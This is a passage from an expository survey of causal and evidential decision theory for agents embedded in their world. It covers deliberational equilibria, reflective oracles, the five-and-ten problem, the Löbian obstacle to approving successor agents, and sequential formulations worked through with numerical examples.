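Weirich's own rule disregards an objection to an act if following the objection would lead back to that act. If an agent sure of A would prefer B, but an agent sure of B would prefer A, then B's advantage doesn't rule out A. From the acts that remain, the agent takes the one with the highest expected utility on the assumption that it chooses that act. In the Psychopath Button both acts remain, and refraining has the higher expected utility, 0 against −90. In Newcomb's problem the rule eliminates taking one box, because taking both is better and an agent sure of taking both wouldn't prefer taking one. The rule therefore gives Egan's verdict about the button and the causalist's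 verdict about the boxes. But its final comparison takes account of what each act would reveal about the past, which is the kind of reasoning that causalists object to in EDT.

### Deliberation as a process

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that takes time. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it as a loop. The agent's probabilities for its acts affect its probabilities for the states, which change how good each act looks and so how likely the agent is to choose it. In the simplest version, the probability of an act rises at a rate proportional to the act's current advantage over the alternative.

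In the Psychopath Button, let p be the agent's probability that it will press. If psychopaths always press and nobody else does, p is also its probability of being a psychopath, and

U(press) = −90p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 100p

Suppose the agent raises p by half a percentage point for each unit of advantage in pressing. If it starts at 2%, pressing is worth 8, so p rises by four points to 6%. Pressing is then worth 4, and p rises by two points to 8%. An agent that starts at 50% values pressing at −40 and drops to 30%, then to 20%. Both agents are approaching 10%, where pressing is worth 0, the same as refraining. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state in which the agent's assessment of its acts gives it no reason to change its probabilities. An agent that started at 2% and reacted four times as strongly would jump to 18%, where pressing is worth −8, then return to 2% and repeat the cycle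 without ever reaching equilibrium. Armendt notes that such swings can die out if agents react less strongly as deliberation goes on.

Philosophers who use this model disagree about the role of the equilibrium. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent is always at equilibrium, and that an agent acting with a 10% credence that it will press is performing a mixed act, one part pressing to nine parts refraining. James Joyce argues that an agent should use all the free information it can get before it decides, and that deliberation keeps supplying information until the agent reaches equilibrium. The agent may then pick either act. Armendt thinks neither requirement is needed, because CDT gives the right advice for the agent's beliefs at each moment, and an agent that runs out of time may act on whatever it believes when it stops. In practice, all three accounts support the same shortcut,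 which Armendt sums up as "just pick".

In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that the mixed-act proposal relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's view. In the Psychopath Button, each act has a causal expected utility of 0 at the equilibrium. But if one in ten of the agents at that equilibrium presses, and only psychopaths press, the average result for all agents there is −9, while agents who refrain get 0. A causalist can reply that the pressers were psychopaths anyway, just as two-boxers reply that the million dollars was already in the box for the people who found it.

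Arif Ahmed objects that nobody could be 90% sure of doing one thing while perfectly indifferent between it and the alternative, unless they had given up their agency. Schwarz replies that someone can settle on one of two equally good options and be confident of taking it. For unstable problems, he accepts something like Ahmed's description, in that the agent controls its state of indecision while a process below the level of reasons selects the movement.

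Ahmed also argues from a case with a second button, B, which kills all psychopaths too. Pressing B reduces the agent's payoff by 1 unit but is no evidence of psychopathy. Pressing B is better than doing nothing. If the agent must press one of the two buttons, CDT favours the original button, A, because its payoff is higher whether or not the agent is a psychopath. Ahmed concludes that CDT must rank A above doing nothing. Schwarz answers that A does not have the same value in both problems. An agent forced to choose between A and B becomes confident that it will press A and that it is a psychopath, and it expects a payoff of −90. If the alternative to A is doing nothing, the agent remains 90% confident that it isn't a psychopath. Preferences carry over from one problem to the next only if the agent's beliefs stay the same, and here its beliefs depend on which options it has.

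Deliberation can also bring EDT closer to CDT. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that once an agent knows its own beliefs and desires, its act gives it no further evidence about what the predictor saw. On this view, the probability of the million given one box and its probability given two get closer together as the agent deliberates. Huttegger reports Skyrms's finding that they may not get close enough for EDT to agree with CDT. EDT favours one box until the two probabilities are within a tenth of a percentage point of each other, because at that point the expected gain from the million is only $1,000. An agent increasingly inclined to take one box can therefore settle just short of certainty. Huttegger changes one assumption of the model and finds that EDT agrees with CDT in more cases, though not when agents expect to be less than fully effective in carrying out their choices.

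### More than one equilibrium

A problem can also have too many ratifiable acts. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, which Weirich discusses, a demon rewards the agent for doing what the demon forecast:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 |
| Choose B | 0 | 2 |

If the demon never errs, an agent sure of A expects 1 from A and nothing from B, so A is ratifiable. B is also ratifiable, and an agent sure of B expects 2 from it. In a third equilibrium, the agent thinks it has a two-thirds chance of choosing A, and each act is worth 2/3. This equilibrium is unstable, because any small change in that probability leads the agent away from it. An agent that starts at 70% on A values A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, so it ends up choosing A and receives 1.

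Permissive CDT allows the agent to choose any ratifiable act, or more generally to settle at any equilibrium. Best-equilibrium CDT allows only the best equilibrium, which here is choosing B. Schwarz prefers best-equilibrium CDT, partly because permissive CDT seems to let an agent accept a guaranteed loss in one of Ahmed's two-stage problems. Harper's rule is to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility just before the decision, so an agent that is 70% confident of A would choose A. Weirich objects that those expected utilities are out of date by the time the agent has decided.

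Best-equilibrium CDT also has a drawback, as Gallow's example of two boxes with identical contents shows. Both hold $100 if a perfect predictor forecast that the agent would take the left one, and both hold $10 if it forecast the right. Gallow says that a causalist has no reason to prefer either box, because the choice doesn't affect the contents. But both choices are equilibria, and an agent that ranks them by what it expects to receive must take the left box, as EDT also advises. If taking the left box carried a $1 charge, that choice would be unratifiable and best-equilibrium CDT would require the right box, whereas EDT would recommend paying up to $90 for the left. Still, a causalist who adopts the best-equilibrium rule will make some choices because they are good evidence about the past.

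### May the agent have these probabilities at all?

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn deny that an agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Their view is known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction." If they are right, an agent cannot reason as in the last few examples.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examines two of their arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* One assumes that a person's probabilities show up in the bets they will accept. If someone who prefers tea to coffee by about ten cents is offered a bet that costs $9 and pays $10 if she orders coffee, she will buy the bet and order coffee. She would do the same if the bet cost $5. The prices she accepts don't measure how likely she thought she was to order coffee, because she can make sure of winning. This may show only that bets are a bad way to measure this belief.

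The other argument is that such probabilities are no use in choosing. But in Death in Damascus the agent can hardly avoid them. If he thinks there is a 26% probability that the book names Aleppo, and that the book is 90% reliable, he is committed to a 20% probability of going there. If he assigns no probability to his act, he can't assign one to the book's contents either, and then CDT gives no value to either city. Alan Hájek makes a similar point about a man who is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and whose wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the man can have no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for her worrying.

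The man could escape by treating his act as no evidence about the past, so that he thinks the book equally likely to name Aleppo wherever he goes. Some philosophers think that deliberating agents should always do this, in which case even EDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The best argument Ahmed finds for this requirement concerns a gambling addict. Her history of giving in is evidence that she will gamble tonight but no reason to gamble, so it seems that she should ignore such evidence when deliberating. Ahmed replies that "I will gamble" can express either a prediction or an intention, and only the intention should be independent of her history. Schwarz also rejects the requirement, because an addict who doubts her rationality can expect to do one thing while believing that she ought to do another.

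In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek argues against every version he considers of the ban on assigning probabilities to one's own acts while deliberating. He argues that people who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty. Under the ban, a person loses her probabilities for her acts when she starts to deliberate and regains them when she stops, though she has observed nothing new. The ban also allows onlookers to assign probabilities to her acts but doesn't allow her to, even though she has better evidence about her own mind.

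Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, find these gaps less alarming. They note that a satnav has no current route while it is recalculating. Similarly, if Miss Marple was 75% confident at lunch that the butler did it and is now considering new evidence, it would be misleading to report her confidence as 75%. They see deliberation as a similar kind of updating about one's own actions. Whether the earlier number still counts as a probability is partly a matter of terminology, and they think much of the dispute is too. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* extends this diagnosis to Joyce, who rejects the ban but holds that a deliberating agent may set aside its evidence about what it is likely to do. On this reading, Joyce and the defenders of the ban largely agree. Vavova likewise takes the thesis to be about using such evidence in deliberation, and replies to Hájek that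 he has overlooked its most plausible version.

A disagreement remains for CDT, however. Joyce's agent may ignore a forecast that it will probably gamble, but in an unstable problem it must still consider what its current leaning suggests about the states. If the man in Damascus ignored that evidence too, he could set off for Aleppo without realizing that the book probably named it.

### The acts of a successor

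Even a strict version of the ban can apply only to the present choice, and Liu and Price note that its supporters let an agent assign probabilities to its acts at other times. Sophisticated choice requires such probabilities. The worker choosing in January could not compare the cash with the pension without a probability that she would save the cash in December.

The reasons for the ban also don't apply when a later self will make the choice. In January the worker can't guarantee that she will win a bet on her December conduct, because by December she will be free to decide again. The probability is useful to her, and she is not yet making the December choice. A defender of resolute choice may say that she can make that choice in January. If her January decision settles the matter, she will have no choice left to make in December and so has no successor to predict. If it doesn't, she needs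 to know how likely she is to stick to it. In Newcomb Insurance, where the agent chooses its boxes and then has a chance to bet on the predictor's accuracy, it has to predict its later bet in the same way.

An agent that is allowed to predict its successor's choice may still fail to do so. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the possibility that some free choices are unpredictable even for someone with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent never randomises. A predecessor also couldn't announce a correct forecast to a successor that reads it and does the opposite.

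The agent also needs to know which version of CDT its successor follows. Suppose the agent can take 1.5 units now or let its successor play the Nice Demon game. A successor that follows best-equilibrium CDT will choose B and get 2, so the agent should let it play. A successor that follows permissive CDT may get 1 or 2, so playing is worth 1 + s, where s is now the probability that it chooses B. The agent should then let it play only if s is above one half, but knowing that the successor is rational isn't enough to work out s. The agent also needs to know what probability the successor will initially give to choosing A, since starting above two-thirds leads it to choose A. The agent might be able to change that starting point. If leaving a note that says "expect to choose B" before the demon makes its forecast would move the successor from A to B, the note is worth 1 unit.

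## How can an agent model a world that contains itself?

An agent that leaves copies of its own code to act for it needs to predict what that code will do. The obvious method is to run the code. This works for the worker's bonus, because what she does in December does not depend on anyone's prediction of it. It fails when the code's output depends on the prediction, or when two agents try to predict each other by running each other's code.

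### The program that does the opposite

Suppose that a program F could read the code of any other program and correctly report whether it will output 0 or 1. Then anyone could write a program D that gives its own code to F and outputs the opposite of F's answer. (A standard technique called quining lets a program contain a full description of itself.) Any answer F gives about D is wrong, and if F never answers, it has not predicted D. So no such F exists. Logicians call this argument diagonalisation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the task to drawing an accurate map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently.

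*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows what this means for agents with the game of Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But if the first can predict that, it will play tails, which contradicts the assumption. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, neither finishes. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop, does not help, because it cannot answer questions about programs that use the oracle.

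The argument rules out a predictor that is right about every program, including those that can consult it. It doesn't rule out Newcomb's predictor, who can read a committed two-boxer's code and see that the code outputs "both boxes" regardless of the forecast. It also doesn't rule out an agent predicting a successor that is simpler than itself or has no access to the forecast.

Learning from experience doesn't remove the difficulty either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute AIXI exactly, so its hypotheses don't include an environment containing a second AIXI. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) calls this "a pretty fundamental flaw".

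*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing hypothesis by hand only moves the problem. If the first player adds the second's strategy to its list of hypotheses, its own best strategy may change to one that the second player's list lacks. If the second player then adds that strategy, its own best strategy may change in turn, and so on. Game theorists say that players' beliefs have a grain of truth if they give some probability to what the other players will actually do. The difficulty is finding a list of strategies that already contains the best replies to the strategies on it. CDT and EDT both face this difficulty, since the argument doesn't depend on how the players value their acts.

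### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the paradox by allowing some answers to be random. Their reflective oracle is an imaginary device that takes a program M and a number p, and answers whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M may use the same oracle. The oracle obeys three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
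- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds it has for that question.

A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 more than half the time, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the program output 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it output 1 less than half the time, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1. So it must output 1 exactly half the time, with the oracle answering yes or no with equal probability. If the program asked about 70% instead, it would output 1 exactly 70% of the time, and the oracle would answer yes 30% of the time.

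By asking a reflective oracle enough questions, a program can estimate another program's probability to any precision, but it can never establish that the probability is exactly one half. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such an oracle exists. The theorem guarantees at least one way of answering all the questions that is still correct after every program has acted on the answers.

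They then define a CDT agent. They write the world as a program W that contains the agent's program A. W_A(a) is the same world with A's output replaced by the act a, much as an intervention sets an act by hand. The agent should choose

the act a that maximises E[u(W_A(a))]

where u is the agent's utility function, on a scale from 0 to 1. It cannot find this act by running W_A(a) many times, since that world may contain other agents that are busy running it. So it considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

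[u(W_A(1)) − u(W_A(0)) + 1] / 2

This program outputs 1 more than half the time exactly when act 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore asks the oracle whether the program outputs 1 more than half the time, and performs act 1 if the answer is yes and act 0 if it is no. In the paper's example, act 0 pays $20 and act 1 pays $15. If these payoffs have utilities of 1 and 0.75, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

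The same approach works when the world contains several such agents. In Matching Pennies, let the first player play heads with probability p and the second with probability q. The first does better with heads if q is above one half, and the second does better with heads if p is below one half. If q were above one half, the first would always play heads, so the second would always play tails and q would be 0, a contradiction. Assuming q is below one half leads to a similar contradiction, so q must be one half, and the same reasoning shows that p must be too. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

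This result depends on CDT, because each agent, when choosing, considers changing only its own output and holds every other program in the world fixed. Two copies of such an agent therefore defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, as the software twins did.

A shared oracle also helps an agent predict its successor in the Nice Demon problem, in which the demon rewards the agent for doing what it forecast. Suppose that the demon forecasts by running the agent's program separately. Depending on the reflective oracle, the agent always chooses A, always chooses B, or chooses A two-thirds of the time. These are the three equilibria of deliberation. Knowing that a successor follows CDT isn't enough to determine which of them to expect, but an agent that shares the successor's oracle can query it to find out.

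Death in Damascus fits this framework less well. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when the question is the same. If Death runs the man's program to fill in his book, the man goes to Aleppo half the time, and the book independently names Aleppo half the time. Death therefore catches him only 50% of the time despite having read all of his code, whereas the predictor in the original story is 90% reliable. The man's chances are the same as under William Harper's coin-tossing proposal, and Fallenstein and colleagues themselves compare the oracle's conditions to ratifiability.

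### Learning about equals and about oneself

The first proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to compute one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until it settles on the right one. Nobody can tell when the guess has settled, so an agent with a deadline would have to act on a guess that might still be wrong.

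*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the result by constructing a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best replies to any reasonable beliefs about the class. Players who start with such beliefs and know which game they are repeating come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium. Players who don't know the game can explore too little if they always choose the best reply, so they need Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and draws again. Players who do this approach equilibrium even if they begin without knowing that the other players exist.

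Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. One, by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, applies to games where a tiny random amount is added to each player's rewards. A rational player in Matching Pennies mixes heads and tails only if the two are exactly equally good, and after this disturbance they almost never are. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class does not allow arbitrary disturbances of this kind, and that the oracle can adjust players' beliefs until the two options tie exactly. The oracle can do this because it sets the probabilities where a program never halts. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the players' randomness depend heavily on the oracle.

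All the agents must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for players in general but more sensible when an agent is predicting itself. This assumption also seems reasonable for an agent and a successor it has built, since the builder can pass on its own way of settling ties.

Wyeth and colleagues apply their method to Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own later acts instead of planning them. It calculates the expected value of each available act by assuming that its later acts will follow its model of itself, then picks the act with the highest value. This is close to sophisticated choice, except that the agent learns what it will do from its past behavior. They show that, with a reflective oracle, such an agent's beliefs can include the strategy it is actually following, which nobody had shown before.

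Self-AIXI can treat an act it is considering as evidence about which strategy it is following, and so about what it will do later. In a footnote in the same paper, Wyeth and colleagues point out that one formula in the original work leaves this update out. An agent using that formula would be a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, whereas the intended agent is evidential. The two agents could have identical records and self-models and still assign different values to the same act.

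Meulemans and colleagues face the same choice and state it openly. Their agents have beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. To compare acts, an agent can condition on each act, or it can intervene, which here means updating its beliefs about the universe on what it observes but not on what it does. Suppose that an agent thinks it equally likely that it and its twin both cooperate and that they both defect, with these payoffs to the agent:

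| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Conditioning gives cooperation a value of 3 and defection a value of 1. Intervening leaves the twin's probability of cooperating at one half, which gives cooperation a value of 1.5 and defection a value of 3. Meulemans and colleagues choose conditioning because it allows new ways to cooperate and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities.

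These are reasons for building evidential agents, but they don't show that such agents choose correctly. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that favours simple hypotheses will treat its own behaviour as evidence about its environment, because a universe containing similar agents takes less code to describe. A causalist can accept this, just as two-boxers accept that their choice is evidence about whether the million is in the box.

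### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe a simple program that can get this wrong. The program knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever the program takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of this form:

"If I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y."

If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. If its search runs out, it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof.

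The explanation is a result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem applies to any proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If the system proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then it also proves P. Writing □P for "P is provable", this is

□(□P → P) → □P

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose P has a proof. The program will then find a proof that favours the $5, take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false first part is true. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program's proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The program therefore finds a proof and takes the $5.

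Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no false step, and the program never takes the $10, so its behaviour never exposes anything wrong with the proof. Changing how the program searches for proofs helps only in easy cases. A program that compares the notes using the shortest proofs will usually find non-spurious ones first, but when the payouts are harder to work out, the spurious proof may be shorter.

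Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't reliably help either. A robot that always turns left might believe it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to end in disaster, because a damaged robot would do many other foolish things, and so it would keep turning left. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues run a similar risk. Conditioning on an act of probability zero means dividing by zero, so their agents must give every act a nonzero probability. They can do this by including, among the universes they consider possible, one in which everything happens at random. But if most of an unusual act's probability comes from that universe, that universe also determines what the agent expects to follow from the act.

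An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can make the same error. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses agents that use logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims the way a betting market sets prices. A trader in this market can bet that the better act would turn out badly if the agent chose it. The agent then avoids that act, so the market cancels the bet. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time.

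Causal intervention avoids the problem in the simple case. Suppose the program searches for proofs about W_A(5) and W_A(10), the worlds in which its output is replaced by 5 or 10, respectively. These worlds pay $5 and $10 whatever the program actually outputs, so a consistent proof system cannot prove that the second pays nothing. The program takes the $10, even if it has already proved that it will. The five-and-ten problem is therefore not unique to CDT, and it is worse for theories that rely on conditioning or on "if" statements about the agent's own act.

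This escape, however, requires someone to mark where in the world the agent's output goes. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the difficulty is in dividing the world into an agent and an agent-shaped hole, and an agent inside the world does not find the hole already marked. If the agent's code also runs inside a successor or a predictor, the division must specify which of those outputs change along with the agent's own. CDT changes only the output that produces the agent's current action.

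Demski and Garrabrant give an example of how agents can be misled when they learn about neglected acts by occasionally trying one at random. An applicant for a job as a security guard meets an employer who can read her code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the employer may not foresee it, and she learns that stealing is profitable. If she stole as a normal practice, the employer would see this in her code and turn her away. An intervention has the same limitation, because it adds one theft but leaves the code that the employer read unchanged. A causalist will answer that the employer has already read the code when she decides whether to steal, but she still needs to know what sort of code to have before the interview.

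The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent with a successor should ask what the successor's program outputs when given the cash as input. The answer is a definite mathematical fact whether or not the cash ever arrives. The agent should not rely on the statement "If my successor receives the cash, it will burn it", because that is true in ordinary logic whenever the successor never receives the cash. An agent that has proved it will choose the pension can therefore prove the statement too.

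### Approving a successor that uses the same proofs

Suppose the worker lets a cautious program manage the bonus. The program makes a payment only if it can prove, in proof system T, that the payment is safe, meaning that it will not reduce her pension. After a year, the program considers handing the account to a faster program that follows the same rule and also uses T. It searches for a proof that this handover is safe.

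The first program can prove that the second will make a payment only if T proves that payment safe. To conclude that the payment is safe, it needs one more step:

"If T proves that this payment is safe, then it is safe."

By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only if it already proves that the payment is safe. The first program needs the statement for every payment that the second might make, including one that sends the whole balance to a stranger. If T could prove all these statements, it would prove every payment safe, and its proofs would be useless as a test of safety. So the first program cannot approve the handover in this way, even though its successor would apply exactly the same standard. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) makes the general point that a proof system can prove its own proofs of a claim reliable only if it can already prove the claim.

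Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified this difficulty in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, describes agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The Löbian obstacle is that each agent can vouch only for a successor with a weaker proof system, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains. An agent could start with a basic system plus three layers, each adding the assumption that everything below it is sound. It could then approve a successor with two layers, which could approve one with one layer, which could approve one with only the basic system. The line of approved successors would end there, after three handovers, and starting with more layers would only postpone the end.

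The obstacle remains for agents with limited memory and computing time, since Löb's theorem has a version for proofs of limited length. It also affects agents that only have beliefs about their own beliefs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves. For example, the usual logic of belief assumes that a rational agent never believes a contradiction. An agent that believes this about itself also believes that if it believed a contradiction, the contradiction would be true. By Löb's theorem, it then believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics* proposes two weaker logics that block this argument but give up some of the usual assumptions about ideal reasoners.

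*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests one remedy, which is to reduce the successor to an assistant that looks for proofs but does not act. The first program then has to accept only one judgement at a time, rather than every judgement the assistant might make. In the worker's case, the faster program would propose payments and the old one would check the proofs. This is safe, but the old program must still control every payment, so the worker gets a better adviser but not a real successor.

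Delegation is useful because the successor can handle things the agent has not thought through. Someone planning a drive to a new city chooses the route and trusts her later self to deal with the traffic. Demski and Garrabrant use this example to illustrate what Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call Vingean reflection, justified trust in a future self whose exact choices one cannot predict.

Making the agent trust its successors without a proof would be easy, but it leads to the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button someday. Today it reasons that tomorrow's agent will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it now. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Each agent's trust depends only on the trust of the next. According to Demski and Garrabrant, the successful formal results up to 2019 covered only limited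 kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

Probabilistic reasoning offers a better way to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport note in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that, as Stuart Armstrong observed, the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason this way. An agent may expect its successor's payments to be safe without proving that all of them are, just as people rely on their memories while knowing that they sometimes misremember. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve of successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, but those agents follow versions of updateless decision theory, which recommends the responses that would have seemed best before any observations. The results therefore don't establish that a CDT agent would approve a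 CDT successor.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses another possible kind of reasoner, one that makes estimates from incomplete arguments and revises them when it finds better ones. Such a reasoner could become more confident in a claim after learning that a good argument for it exists, even before seeing the argument. The paper describes this form of self-trust as plausible but doesn't prove that it's possible.

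The Löbian obstacle concerns whether the successor's reasoning is sound, not how the successor values acts. It would therefore stop an evidential agent at the same step as a causal one if the evidential agent acted only on proofs. A CDT agent has a separate reason to reject a CDT successor, however sound that successor's reasoning would be. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has not yet scanned the successor, the agent will prefer a successor that takes one box. An evidential agent can keep its own rule, since a successor that follows EDT would take one box anyway.

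## How does the agent value a sequence of its own actions?

CDT's formula gives a value to a single act. The worker could apply it to two steps because her acts in January gave her no evidence about any state she couldn't see. If a predictor or an inherited trait links an agent's acts to such a state, each act also gives the agent's later self some evidence about that state. A formula for a sequence of acts must specify whether the agent may use that evidence when it plans. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) give such formulas for CDT and evidential decision theory in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*.

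### The model

At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next, including any payoff. The agent lives for m steps and wants the largest total utility from its percepts. A hidden state, s, stays the same throughout, and the agent never observes it directly. In Newcomb's problem, s is the contents of the opaque box.

In the causal graph, arrows run from the hidden state to every act and every percept, and from each act and percept to everything that comes later. No arrow runs into s. The agent's model of the world therefore has this form, where hᵢ is the history of acts and percepts before step i:

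P(s, a₁, e₁, …, aₘ, eₘ) = P(s) × Πᵢ P(aᵢ given s, hᵢ) × P(eᵢ given s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

The factor P(aᵢ given s, hᵢ) is the agent's forecast of its own behaviour in each hidden state, and it makes an act informative about s. A model for a chess program would have no such factor, because the board holds no information about the program.

Everitt and colleagues require this factor to be above zero for every act, in every hidden state, after every history that could arise there. Meulemans and colleagues impose a similar requirement so that their agents can condition on any act. The agent's policy, however, is deterministic, with one act for each history. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch because the model represents the agent's beliefs and need not be the process that generates its real history. The agent therefore uses two sources of information about itself: the policy to predict what it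 will do later, and the model to infer what those acts would reveal. If the model gave the policy's acts a probability of 1 in every hidden state, performing them would reveal nothing about the hidden state.

The value of performing act a after history h, and then following the policy, is

V(h, a) = Σₑ P(e given h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(hae)]

Here hae is the history extended by the act and its percept, V(hae) is the value of following the policy from that point, and all values after step m are zero. After every history, the policy must choose the act with the highest value. An agent can find such a policy by working backward from the last step, so this is a form of sophisticated choice. Everitt and colleagues call the policy time consistent, and they regard inconsistency as a planning error in which an agent wrongly anticipates its own acts.

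The intervention removes the model's factor for the present act, which leaves

P(e given h, do(a)) = Σₛ P(s given h) × P(e given s, h, a)

The causal agent predicts the next percept using the beliefs about s that it held before acting. An evidential agent uses P(s | h, a), which updates those beliefs on the action a.

### Two evidential agents and a kitten

Everitt and colleagues find two ways to extend EDT to a sequence of actions. An action-evidential agent conditions its forecast of the next percept on the action it is about to take. A policy-evidential agent conditions on every action its policy would have it take for the rest of its life. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call a rule of the action-evidential type "somewhat short-sighted" because an agent following it plans ahead without conditioning on the decisions it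 intends to make.

Sequential Toxoplasmosis is meant to separate the two evidential agents. The agent has a 50% chance of carrying the parasite that makes people fond of cats, and it can first see a doctor, who will cure it. If it doesn't, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, while an infected one meets a kitten only 20% of the time and otherwise falls sick without meeting one. Seeing the doctor lowers utility by 4, sickness lowers it by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. In the agent's model, an infected agent that meets the kitten pets it 80% of the time and a healthy one 20% of the time. Both evidential agents would therefore leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of infection, but they disagree about whether to see the doctor.

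Staying away is no evidence of infection, since the model makes infected and healthy agents equally likely to do it. The action-evidential agent therefore expects to fall sick straight away with probability 2/5 and to meet a kitten with probability 3/5. If it meets the kitten and leaves it alone, the chance that it is infected falls to 1/21. Staying away is worth

2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × 1/21 × (−10) = −30/7, or about −4.3

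This is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent assigns the same two percepts probabilities of 10/31 and 21/31. It values staying away at −110/31, about −3.5, and doesn't go. Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent treats the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it is healthy.

The arithmetic does not support this explanation. In the formal version, an agent that has just fallen sick still has one more act to perform, which changes nothing. The model assigns each option for this act a probability of one half. The policy specifies one of the options, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the branch where the agent falls sick. Without this idle act, that branch would have a probability of 20/41, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too. Infected agents seldom meet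 a kitten in this example, so they seldom get a chance to violate a policy of leaving kittens alone.

A policy-evidential agent can also make an event seem less likely by planning to respond to it with an improbable idle act. Everitt and colleagues consider this strategy for rain and argue that it would mostly fail, because the improbable act would usually be a poor choice once the rain came, and the later self would not perform it. But the later self has no reason to avoid an idle act. If a sick agent could choose between two pointless gestures, and the model gave one of them a probability of 1%, the value of staying away would be about −0.6 under a policy that included the unlikely gesture.

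The intended verdict does follow if willingness to leave a kitten alone is a trait the agent has whether or not it meets one. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones have the trait, an agent that has it is only 20% likely to be infected, and staying away is worth −2. The published definition conditions on acts along the path the agent actually takes, so it does not capture a trait if the situation that would reveal it never arises.

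Everitt and colleagues report these verdicts for their five problems:

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with Precommitment | Refuses the contract, one box | Refuses the contract, one box | Signs, one box |
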